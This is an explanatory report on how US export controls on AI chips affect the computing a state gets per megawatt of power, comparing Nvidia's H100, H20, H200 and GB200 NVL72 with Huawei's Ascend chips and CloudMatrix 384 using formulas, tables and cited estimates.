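# Unequal AI chips and power limits: how export controls change the computing a state gets per megawatt

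## What determines how much computing a megawatt supports?

Specialised chips train and run AI models by multiplying and adding enormous quantities of numbers. Each operation uses a little electricity, and the amount depends on the chip. The United States restricts the sale of its most advanced AI chips, and of the machinery for making them, to China and several other states. Many data centres in those states use older chips, versions that manufacturers have cut down to comply with the rules, or domestic chips from less advanced factories. These generally do less computing per watt.

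Two facilities that draw the same power can differ greatly in how much computing they support, so measuring only their electricity would not reveal the difference. Based on the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, 100 megawatts (MW) supplied to racks of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 would support a peak of roughly 124,000 petaflops per second (PFLOP/s), where one PFLOP/s is a million billion operations per second. The same power supplied to Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 would support about 54,000 PFLOP/s.

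Electricity use is one of the few things about a data centre that leaves traces outside the building, so analysts try to measure it to estimate how much computing a site holds. Some researchers also list power meters inside data centres as a possible way for states to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI (for example, Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). Both uses need a conversion factor, the amount of computing per unit of power.

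### From megawatts to operations

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single multiplication or addition of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these that a machine does each second. One is an amount and the other a speed, much as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. A chip has a speed in FLOP/s; a finished training run has a total in FLOP. The link between a facility's electrical load and that total is a multiplication:

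total operations = facility power ÷ PUE × share of IT power going to AI systems × peak FLOP/s per watt × utilisation × time

If power is in watts and time is in seconds, the result is a number of operations. A factor-of-two error in any term makes the result wrong by a factor of two.

Facility power in the formula is the load of the whole site with all its chips working at their rated power. Substations and gas turbines, which are visible from above, help in estimating it, as do the backup generators often listed in permit applications in the United States. *Methodology*, by the research institute Epoch AI, notes that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak load, increasingly so at the largest sites. These clues indicate a site's capacity. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. The formula accounts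 for idle hours in its utilisation term. A meter reading already reflects them, so if facility power comes from a meter, including idle time in utilisation would count it twice.

PUE, power usage effectiveness, is a facility's total power divided by its IT power. IT power is what the servers, storage and network equipment use; cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion make up the rest. At a PUE of 1.25, every 100 watts of IT equipment requires another 25 watts for the rest of the facility. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, citing a 2024 report on US data-centre energy use, gives 2023 averages of 1.43 for American data centres and 1.14 for specialised AI facilities. Operators normally state PUE as an average over a period. To convert between facility and IT capacity, Epoch AI uses peak PUE, which is somewhat higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days, and assumes 1.2 for the largest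 cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. An outsider rarely knows the exact value, but the range is narrow. With the same IT equipment, a facility at Google's 2025 average of 1.09 supports only about a third more computing per megawatt than one at 1.44, an industry average for large data centres.

An outsider can also estimate IT power directly, without using either term. AI data centres produce so much heat that most have their cooling units outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI counts the units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and divides by a factor that accounts for heat from sources other than IT equipment. It believes 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

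The share of IT power going to AI systems depends on what else is in the building. Even a site devoted to AI uses some IT power for other equipment, chiefly the network between the AI servers. Epoch AI puts total IT power at 1.14 times the power of the AI servers, for every type of chip, which makes the share about 88%. (The 1.14 is unrelated to the PUE of the same value.) A campus that also hosts ordinary cloud services would have a much lower share, which can only partly be judged from outside. At a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, the subject of Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the cooling equipment suggests AI work in two of the three zones but not in the third.

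Peak FLOP/s per watt is the term that export controls act on. It depends on the chip's design and on how small and energy-efficient its transistors are, and satellite images don't show it. When no company has disclosed the chips at a site, Epoch AI infers them from who owns the hardware and what that owner was buying about a quarter earlier. This works tolerably for an American cloud company with known suppliers, but it is a much weaker guide for a state that mixes imported, smuggled and domestic chips. For such a state, this term could have the largest error.

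The peak figure also depends on precision, the number of bits that a chip uses to store each number. Common formats use 16 bits (FP16 and BF16), 8 bits (FP8) or 4 bits (FP4). Numbers with more bits are more exact but take more storage and processing, and AI developers have been moving to shorter ones, according to Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*. Halving the bits usually doubles the peak speed. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, does 989 trillion operations a second in FP16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8, so a figure for FLOP/s per watt means little without the precision. On its data sheets, Nvidia normally quotes speeds "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. These are double the "dense" speeds that apply to most work.

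Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a real workload achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and some wait for work. PUE does not capture these losses. *From Chips to Grids*, a report by the European think tank interface, argues that a cluster can look efficient on that measure while its hardware is underused, and puts typical utilisation in clusters with many clients at 30–40%. No one outside the building can see utilisation, and it is hard to infer even with meters inside. Baker and colleagues list working out the best achievable utilisation for a given workload and cluster, and its power signature, as an open research problem.

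Satellite images show roughly when a site begins to operate, but it is hard to observe how long a particular job runs. Epoch AI points out that a facility may run many workloads in parallel or serve several users. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the computing that any single training run there could use.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose two facilities have the same 125 MW capacity and the same cooling, and are used in the same way. Facility A's chips deliver 1 trillion FLOP/s per watt, counting all the power their servers use. Facility B's chips deliver 0.4 trillion.

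| | Facility A | Facility B |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 125 MW | 125 MW |
| IT power (PUE of 1.25) | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Power to AI systems (80% of IT power) | 80 MW | 80 MW |
| Peak speed | 80,000 PFLOP/s | 32,000 PFLOP/s |
| Speed at 50% utilisation | 40,000 PFLOP/s | 16,000 PFLOP/s |
| Operations in 10 million seconds (about 116 days) | 4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 |

A does 2.5 times as much. To match it, B would need either 312.5 MW or about 290 days.

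Suppose B also has worse cooling, with a PUE of 1.5, and less mature software, so that its chips reach 40% of peak instead of 50%. B's total drops to about 1.07 × 10^26 operations, and the gap grows from 2.5 times to 3.75 times with the same chips. If B's engineers instead got 60% of peak out of their chips while A stayed at 50%, the original gap of 2.5 times would shrink to about 2.1.

### Chip, rack and building

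In the example, "per watt" refers to the power of whole AI servers. Published figures often use a different measure, such as the thermal design power on a chip's data sheet, which is roughly the most that the chip alone can draw continuously. A working server also has extra memory, network hardware and ordinary processors that prepare the chip's tasks. The server needs switches and cables to connect it to other servers, and a cooling plant.

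Server and building overhead cuts the H100's computing per watt by more than half. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists the bare chip at up to 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt in FP16. To account for processors, switches and storage, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82, a number it derived from Nvidia's specifications for an H100 server. That lowers the H100's figure to about 0.77 trillion FLOP/s per watt. Dividing by the AI-facility PUE of 1.14 gives about 0.67 for the whole building. This is consistent with the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* that a data centre draws roughly twice the combined rated power of its chips. The server multiplier depends on the design, and Epoch AI gets 1.74 from the specifications of the newer GB200 NVL72.

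Comparing two facilities is therefore misleading if their power is measured at different boundaries. Facility A above supports 1,000 PFLOP/s per megawatt of AI servers, 800 per megawatt of IT power and 640 per megawatt at the facility's meter. The corresponding figures for Facility B are 400, 320 and 256. Dividing A's server figure by B's meter figure gives a ratio of 3.9, but the ratio is 2.5 when both are measured at the same boundary.

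Even when the power of two systems is measured at the same boundary, the efficiency ratio between them can depend on whether that boundary is the chip, the rack or the building. A maker of weaker chips can compensate by joining more of them together, but this takes more switches and often optical links between racks, which need more power than short copper cables inside a single rack. The gap per rack can then be wider than the gap per chip. Cooling adds further differences, which may depend more on the climate or the owner's budget than on anything export controls affect. The complete computing system is the most useful boundary for judging how chip restrictions affect efficiency, but an inspector working from a reading at the grid connection has to use the whole building.

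### H100-equivalents

Data centres often contain a mixture of chips, so analysts add them up in a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a chip's peak speed as a multiple of the H100's. Epoch AI uses the H100 as the reference chip because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. To calculate a chip's H100e, analysts divide its dense 8-bit speed by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

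Epoch AI chose 8 bits because, as far as it knows, the leading laboratories now train mostly in 8-bit formats, which are also common in inference (running finished models). Total processing performance, the measure that US export rules use to classify chips, multiplies operations per second by the bits in each number. The choice between the two measures seldom matters much, because a chip that does half as many 16-bit operations as 8-bit ones scores the same on both.

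The choice of number format matters for a chip without a fast 8-bit mode. Huawei's Ascend 910C has no native support for FP8, so in its analysis of Huawei's chips Epoch AI divides the 910C's FP16 speed by the H100's FP16 speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Under this rule, a hypothetical chip that does 800 trillion FP16 operations per second and has no FP8 mode counts as 0.81 of an H100. But if the job uses 8-bit numbers and the chip processes them no faster than 16-bit ones, it still does 800 trillion operations per second while an H100 does 1,979 trillion, so it should count as only 0.40. The rule is accurate for 16-bit work but can overstate such a chip's performance in 8-bit training by a factor of two. Estimates of Chinese computing that rely on the 910C have the same ambiguity.

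H100-equivalents (H100e) per megawatt is a convenient conversion factor, provided that it specifies whether the megawatts are IT power or facility power. In Epoch AI's *Records*, a sample entry for the OpenAI and Oracle site at Abilene, Texas, lists 254,674 H100e, 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power. That is about 1,240 H100e per megawatt of IT power, or 880 per megawatt of facility power.

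The H100e measures only arithmetic speed, but inference, which means running a finished model for users, often depends more on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. It has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the contemporary H200 but high memory bandwidth. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China probably bought equal only about 224,000 H100e, yet an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference.

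Epoch AI has since built a separate index for inference that includes memory and communication between chips. Including these changes the measured growth. Over a year, capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6 times, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's list of publications on *AI chips*.

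## Why do export controls leave some states with less efficient chips?

The American export rules for AI chips limit a chip's speed, its speed per square millimetre of silicon, and its memory bandwidth, but not its computing per watt. Separate rules keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Lower efficiency is a side effect of how chip designers, factories and customers adapt to these rules. It also results partly from the Chinese government's policy on which chips its companies may buy.

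### Chips that fit under the thresholds

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classifies AI chips by two measures. The first, total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. BIS counts only dense speeds and uses the highest result if a chip's number formats give different ones. The second, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a performance density of 19.4.

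The present structure dates from October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original thresholds. Under the wording in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a data-centre chip needs a licence for China if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. A chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 needs one if its performance density is at least 1.6, and a chip between 1,600 and 2,400 needs one if its density is at least 3.2. Below 1,600, these thresholds don't require a licence at any density.

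Nvidia's H20 falls just under both the 2,400 TPP and 3.2 density thresholds. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) lists it at 296 trillion operations per second, with a density of 2.9 and a power rating of 400 watts. The 296 must be the 8-bit speed, because the article puts the H100 at 6.68 times as fast, which matches the H100's 8-bit speed. Multiplying 296 by 8 bits gives a TPP of 2,368.

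The table compares the H20 with two chips that the thresholds do cover. The H100 and H200 figures come from Nvidia's H100 data sheet and its H200 data sheet (2023). The H20 figures are second-hand because Nvidia does not seem to have published a data sheet for it. A would-be buyer who asked for one in *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, was referred to the sales team.

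| | H100 | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | about 15,800 | about 15,800 | 2,368 |
| Peak FP16 speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 989 | 989 | 148 |
| Rated chip power | 700 W | 700 W | 400 W |
| Trillion FLOP/s per watt | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.37 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Memory bandwidth per watt | 4.8 GB/s | 6.9 GB/s | 10 GB/s |

The H100 does about 3.8 times as much arithmetic per watt as the H20. Dividing each chip's TPP by its performance density gives an area of about 816 square millimetres for both, so Nvidia kept a full-size piece of silicon in the H20 and used only a small part of its arithmetic capacity. Speed fell by a factor of 6.7, but rated power fell by a factor of only 1.75, because the H20 still has fast memory and the H100's full 900 GB/s links to neighbouring chips, which also need power. Rated power is a maximum, so an H20 doing pure arithmetic may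 draw well under 400 watts, in which case 3.8 overstates the gap.

The H20 does less computation per watt than the H100, but it moves about twice as much data to and from memory per watt, which is an advantage in inference. A single factor for converting megawatts to computing at a site full of H20s would therefore be too high for work limited by computation or too low for work limited by memory.

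Much of the loss in efficiency comes from the density threshold. A chip with a TPP just under 1,600 needs no licence, however dense it is, but one with a higher TPP has to spread its arithmetic over more silicon to avoid the licence requirement. At the H100's density, the smaller chip would measure about 82 square millimetres and could in principle match the H100's computing per watt. But a buyer would need ten of them to equal one H100, plus the equipment to connect them. The 2022 thresholds did not have this effect, because Nvidia met them with the H800, which kept the H100's speed in AI arithmetic and gave up much of its link bandwidth. Its computing per watt on paper stayed the same.

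### The H200: licensed, then stuck

The H200 has the same arithmetic speed and rated power as the H100, so a Chinese data centre that replaced H20s with H200s would get nearly four times as much arithmetic per watt of chip power. The H200 is still less efficient than the newer Blackwell generation. Counting the power used by the whole server, an H100 or H200 delivers about 0.77 trillion FLOP/s per watt in FP16, compared with roughly 1.24 trillion for a Blackwell GB200 NVL72 rack.

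Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would deny licences to export advanced AI chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Applicants must also state the chip's peak power consumption at maximum TPP. BIS does not limit peak power, but it can use the figure to calculate the nominal performance per watt of each model it licenses.

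Few of these chips have reached working data centres in mainland China. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). US restrictions were not the only obstacle, since by 11 May BIS had approved licences for 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies linked to China, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026) took these totals from a House Foreign Affairs Committee report.

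Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, drawing on Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

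The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with $2.4 billion in sales, which would come to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of what a data-centre chip of this class costs. Nvidia can't have booked most of them as sales in that quarter, and the 600,000 may itself be too high. Washington's policy has not changed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 remained the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could have, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*.

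Chinese companies can also rent better chips in other countries, using those countries' electricity instead of China's. A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone supplying controlled chips needs a licence if they know that the data centre will give companies from China, or from other states under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, or roughly one megawatt of AI servers. If BIS enforces the rule strictly, more Chinese computing will have to run in China, on the chips available there.

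### What China's factories can make

Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series. The Taiwanese company TSMC made the first of them, the 2019 Ascend 910, on its 7 nm process. The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and Huawei turned to SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer.

SMIC's difficulty is lithography, the step in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto silicon with light. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light, whose very short wavelength lets them draw very fine lines in one exposure, but export controls keep these machines out of China. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and exposes the same layer several times with shifted patterns, which is slower, more expensive and more prone to error. Epoch AI expects this to limit SMIC to the equivalent of a 5 nm process or worse until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best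 process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia is using for its Rubin chips, fits about 224 million.

Density affects energy because of how transistors work. Each time one switches, it uses an amount of energy roughly proportional to

capacitance × voltage²

where capacitance is the amount of charge that the transistor and its wiring hold per volt. Smaller transistors and shorter wires hold less charge, so each switch, and therefore each multiplication, costs less. A newer process usually runs at a slightly lower voltage too. But voltage has fallen slowly for many years, so a process with twice the density does not halve the energy per operation. The twofold density gap between SMIC and TSMC probably overstates the energy gap between them.

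Having fewer transistors per square millimetre also pushes designers towards inefficient choices. They can compensate by using more silicon or by running the same silicon faster. Running it faster usually requires a higher voltage, and because the energy per switch is proportional to the square of the voltage, a 10% increase in voltage raises that energy by 21%. Using more silicon is more efficient, but a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect, and SMIC has trouble producing enough good chips.

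Huawei's move from TSMC to SMIC illustrates this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the original Ascend 910 with the 910B of 2022, which it believes SMIC makes on a 7 nm process. The original had 30 to 32 active cores (the blocks that do the arithmetic). The 910B has only 20 to 25, either because defects forced Huawei to switch some off or because it made the chip smaller to get more chips from each silicon wafer. Peak FP16 speed still rose from 320 to 400 trillion operations per second. CSET attributes half of the increase to a faster clock and a quarter to an extra unit in each core. The last quarter came from Huawei counting operations that it had previously left out. Without that change, the 910B's peak speed, and its computing per watt on paper, would be 5% lower. CSET did not compare the two chips' power use, but running fewer cores at a higher speed generally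 takes more power than running more cores at a lower speed.

Memory adds to the problem. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor, and moving each bit between the two uses energy. The H100 can move 3.35 TB/s, or about 27 trillion bits per second. If each bit takes 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), this traffic would use about 107 watts, or 15% of the chip's rated power. An older memory type that needed 5 picojoules per bit would use 134 watts for the same traffic. The processor also draws some power while it waits for slow memory.

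Since December 2024 the United States has restricted sales of HBM to China. The BIS rule covers memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre, which includes the types that AI chips use. It exempts memory already packaged with a processor, so the H20's memory did not count as a separate controlled item. Chinese memory makers are about two generations behind the leaders, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which went into mass production in early 2026, probably avoids HBM and uses something closer to the memory in phones and laptops. This memory has half the bandwidth of the 910C's, but it may not lower the chip's peak FLOP/s per watt, because it is designed to save power. The chip would lose efficiency when its processor has to wait for data.

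### How domestic are the domestic chips?

Many of Huawei's recent chips contain foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip in 2025, found processors made by TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Reuters reported in October 2024 that the research firm TechInsights had also found a TSMC-made processor in a 910B, so CSET's account of that chip may not hold for every unit. Huawei built up large stocks of foreign wafers and memory in 2024 and 2025, partly through smuggling.

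Foreign parts will matter less as stockpiles run out. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, about a third of which (510,000) will contain foreign HBM from stockpiles or smugglers. It expects Huawei to use up the older stockpile during the year. BIS has also made it harder for Huawei to order processors through a front company. Since January 2025, it has presumed that any advanced logic chip leaving a foundry is a controlled data-centre chip. A foundry can overcome this presumption by showing a data sheet from a designer that BIS has approved, or by certifying that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November 2026 rule narrows these options for designers that BIS has not cleared, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

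Efficiency figures for the 910C, including those for the CloudMatrix 384, are for a chip with Taiwanese and Korean parts, so they are a poor guide to what China could build from its own parts alone. A version made entirely in China might use more power for the same work, because its memory would be worse. But later Ascend designs may gain from SMIC's N+3 process, which is newer than the 7 nm process Huawei started with. Whether a 910C figure applies to a new Chinese data centre depends on which chips are in it.

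### More chips, more links

Slower chips also need more network equipment for the same job, which widens the efficiency gap between complete systems. As a hypothetical example, suppose a fast chip does 2,500 trillion FLOP/s on 1,000 watts and a slow one does 400 trillion on 400 watts. Counting only the chips, the fast one is 2.5 times as efficient. If each chip also needs 100 watts of network equipment, the fast chip falls from 2.5 to 2.27 trillion FLOP/s per watt and the slow one from 1.0 to 0.8, so the ratio grows to about 2.8. If the slow chips are spread over so many racks that they need 150 watts each for their links, the ratio reaches 3.1.

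The example somewhat overstates the slow chip's disadvantage, because a chip that produces results less quickly can use a narrower link. Each chip in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has 0.4 TB/s of link bandwidth, compared with 0.9 TB/s in Nvidia's Blackwell rack. But Huawei's system covers 16 racks, and the optical links between them draw power at both ends to convert electrical signals into light and back. Epoch AI notes that the extra switches and optical modules in such systems also take more space and fail more often. Nvidia could build the same kind of network, but its faster chips let it keep most of the heavy traffic inside one rack.

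Huawei chose this design deliberately. A large group of connected chips has a lot of combined memory, which suits some models well. The design uses more electricity, but it lets Huawei build a powerful system out of chips that SMIC can make.

### Beijing's preference for domestic chips

The Chinese government itself avoids American chips, mainly because Washington might cut off the supply again. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the authorities had told state-funded data-centre projects to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Beijing has since restricted H200 imports while encouraging technology companies to use domestic processors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed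 H200 Chips to China* (2026), CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told TechCrunch that China had largely refused H200 deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping them.

This policy increases the electricity needed for the same computing. If the reported 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong exist and went into service, they would supply about 593,000 PFLOP/s in FP16 and need about 770 MW for their servers. Getting the same peak speed from CloudMatrix systems would take about 1,100 MW. The H200s would also add computing equal to about two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

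American controls explain only part of the efficiency gap, and Beijing could narrow it within months by letting in H200s. But the controls did much to create Beijing's preference for domestic chips. Before 2020 Huawei could order chips from TSMC, and Chinese AI companies still buy Nvidia hardware when they can get it, according to Epoch AI. American policy also limits how much Beijing could narrow the gap, because it caps the number of H200s and bars China from buying Blackwell and Rubin chips.

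### Russia, Iran and other states under embargo

The strictest controls apply to 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Under the rules, most of them are worse off than China, because the relaxed policy on the H200 covers only China and Macau, and BIS still presumes that it will deny a licence for the others. None of the others has a chipmaker close to SMIC's level.

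Some of their AI hardware is publicly documented. The November 2021 TOP500 list included Chervonenkis, a supercomputer owned by the Russian company Yandex that used Nvidia's A100, the chip before the H100. An A100 does 312 trillion FP16 operations per second at a rated 400 watts, or 0.78 trillion per watt, a little over half the H100's figure. That machine predates the export controls, so it is little evidence of what Russia has bought since. Chips that reach these countries through intermediaries would not appear in BIS's licence records, and Chinese suppliers may also sell them Ascend chips. Estimating computing from electricity would require separate evidence about the hardware in each country, and the Chinese figures would be a doubtful substitute.

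## How much more power does Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 need than an Nvidia rack?

Analysts usually measure the efficiency gap between Chinese and American AI hardware by comparing Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. One CloudMatrix draws about four times as much power as one Nvidia rack but is about 1.7 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. Based on outside estimates of each system's power, it therefore needs 2.3 to 2.5 times as much power for the same number of operations per second. The gap varies more with the choice of measure than with these estimates. It is more than ninefold for some 4-bit work and almost disappears for memory capacity.

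### Sixteen racks and one rack

A CloudMatrix 384 fills 16 racks. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a technical paper on the system, reports that 12 of them hold 48 servers, each with eight Ascend 910C chips and four of Huawei's own general-purpose processors. The other four racks hold the switches that connect the servers. Each server has seven switch chips on its board, and each of those connects to 16 more in the switch racks, for a total of 448 switch chips. This equipment lets the 384 Ascend chips work almost like one very large server. According to the paper, bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than inside a server, and the added delay is less than a microsecond.

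A GB200 NVL72 is a single rack with 72 Blackwell chips and 36 general-purpose processors. Copper cables connect the Blackwell chips, while Huawei's system uses optical links with a signal-converting device called a transceiver at each end.

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) counted 6,912 of these transceivers in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. *Can Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 Outpace Nvidia's GB200?*, a second-hand summary by Architects' Tech Alliance, splits them into 5,376 for links within the system and 1,536 for links to other systems. The 5,376 internal transceivers work out to 14 per chip, or seven links with a transceiver at each end.

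Reports differ on the speed of the transceivers. Tom's Hardware gives 800 gigabits per second each, while Patel and colleagues and heise's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* give 400. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because seven 400-gigabit links for each of the 384 chips add up to 1,075,200 gigabits per second, the total in Tom's Hardware's own table.

In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar system, code-named Ranger, which connected 256 H100s with optical links, but never put it into production. According to Patel and colleagues, it was too expensive, used too much power and was unreliable.

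### Power per system and power per operation

The fullest public set of figures is a table that Tom's Hardware reproduced from an early version of the SemiAnalysis article. It gives "all-in" power of 559 kW for the CloudMatrix and 145 kW for the Nvidia rack. An Ascend 910C does at most 780 trillion BF16 operations per second, and a Blackwell chip does 2,500 trillion. Both are dense speeds. The conversion factors are:

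CloudMatrix 384: 384 × 780 trillion ≈ 300 PFLOP/s, and 300 ÷ 0.559 MW ≈ 537 PFLOP/s per megawatt

GB200 NVL72: 72 × 2,500 trillion = 180 PFLOP/s, and 180 ÷ 0.145 MW ≈ 1,241 PFLOP/s per megawatt

Ratio: 1,241 ÷ 537 ≈ 2.3

Press reports often confuse the power each system draws with the power needed for the same amount of computing. A CloudMatrix 384 draws 559 kW and an Nvidia rack draws 145 kW, a ratio of 3.9, but Huawei's system is also faster. TweakTown's *Huawei begins deliveries of CloudMatrix 384 AI clusters in China*, for example, gives 3.9 in a sentence about performance per watt. A reader who used that figure to convert megawatts into computing would underestimate a CloudMatrix site's computing by a factor of 1.7. Three CloudMatrix systems have the same peak speed as five Nvidia racks, but they draw 1,677 kW, 2.3 times the racks' 725 kW.

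Power per chip helps explain the gap. Including its share of supporting equipment, an Ascend chip uses about 1,460 watts and a Blackwell chip about 2,010, so the Ascend uses 72% of the power to do 31% of the arithmetic. Slower chips also need more supporting equipment to reach the same total speed. Both systems have one general-purpose processor for every two AI chips, so the CloudMatrix needs 0.64 of these processors per PFLOP/s and the Nvidia rack needs 0.2.

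The optical links account for only a small part of the gap. Architects' Tech Alliance puts each transceiver at about 6.5 watts, so all 6,912 would use about 45 kW, or 8% of the system's power. If they used no power, the ratio would fall only from 2.3 to 2.1. Most of the difference must come from the chips, their memory, the servers and the switches.

Huawei's customers have little reason to mind the extra electricity. Tom's Hardware puts the price of power in some Chinese regions at $56 per megawatt-hour in 2025. At that price, running a CloudMatrix at full power for a year would cost about $274,000, not counting cooling. The system costs $8.2 million, according to Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, a set of reference notes on Huawei's chips.

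### Why SemiAnalysis's figures changed

The SemiAnalysis article no longer contains the ratios that the early reports took from it. It now gives 4.1 times the power per system instead of 3.9, and 2.5 times the power per operation instead of 2.3. Two memory ratios also rose, from 1.8 to 1.9 for bandwidth and from 1.1 to 1.2 for capacity. The subtitle has a different figure, 2.6 times lower FLOP per watt.

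A lower estimate of the Nvidia rack's power would explain the changes in the text. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a page on the firm's benchmarking site, puts the all-in power of each Blackwell chip at 1.87 kW. The rack's 72 chips would then need about 135 kW, 10 kW less than in the early table. If the CloudMatrix stays at 559 kW, the four ratios become 4.1, 2.5, 1.9 and 1.2, as in the current text.

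The ratios alone don't show which estimate changed. Raising the CloudMatrix estimate to about 595 kW and leaving the Nvidia rack at 145 kW would produce the same four numbers after rounding. The newer figure for Blackwell makes it more likely that the Nvidia estimate changed, but Patel and colleagues give no reason for the revision in the public part of their article.

In either case, the estimate moved by about 7% without any change in the hardware. That is a small error for a rough conversion from megawatts to computing, but it makes the second digit of 2.3 or 2.5 unreliable. Other estimates differ by more. Architects' Tech Alliance gives "close to 500 kW" for the CloudMatrix but repeats the 2.3 ratio of power per unit of computing, although 500 kW against 145 kW would make that ratio about 2.1. China Research Collective's *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode* gives 350 to 500 kW without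 a source. The bottom of that range would reduce the ratio to about 1.4.

### What the power figures include

The two power figures may not cover the same equipment. According to Tom's Hardware, the 559 kW includes networking and storage. The article doesn't say what the 145 kW includes, although the table calls both figures "all-in". SemiAnalysis's newer figure for Blackwell covers the general-purpose processors, the network cards and a share of the cooling, but its description doesn't mention storage.

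If the CloudMatrix figure covers more equipment than the Nvidia figure, the ratio of 2.3 is too high, but only a large difference would change it much. For the ratio to fall to 2.0, the 559 kW would have to include about 76 kW of equipment that the Nvidia figure leaves out. The transceivers that connect a CloudMatrix to other systems use only about 10 kW, so storage and external switches would have to make up the rest.

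The 559 kW estimate could also be too low. Patel and colleagues published it in April 2025, two months before the technical paper described the hardware in detail. The summary by Architects' Tech Alliance describes a single level of switches in the network inside the system, but the technical paper describes two, with 336 of the 448 switch chips on the server boards. If the estimate leaves out those 336 chips, it understates the system's power use. If it also leaves out cooling, which the newer Nvidia figure partly includes, the true gap is wider still.

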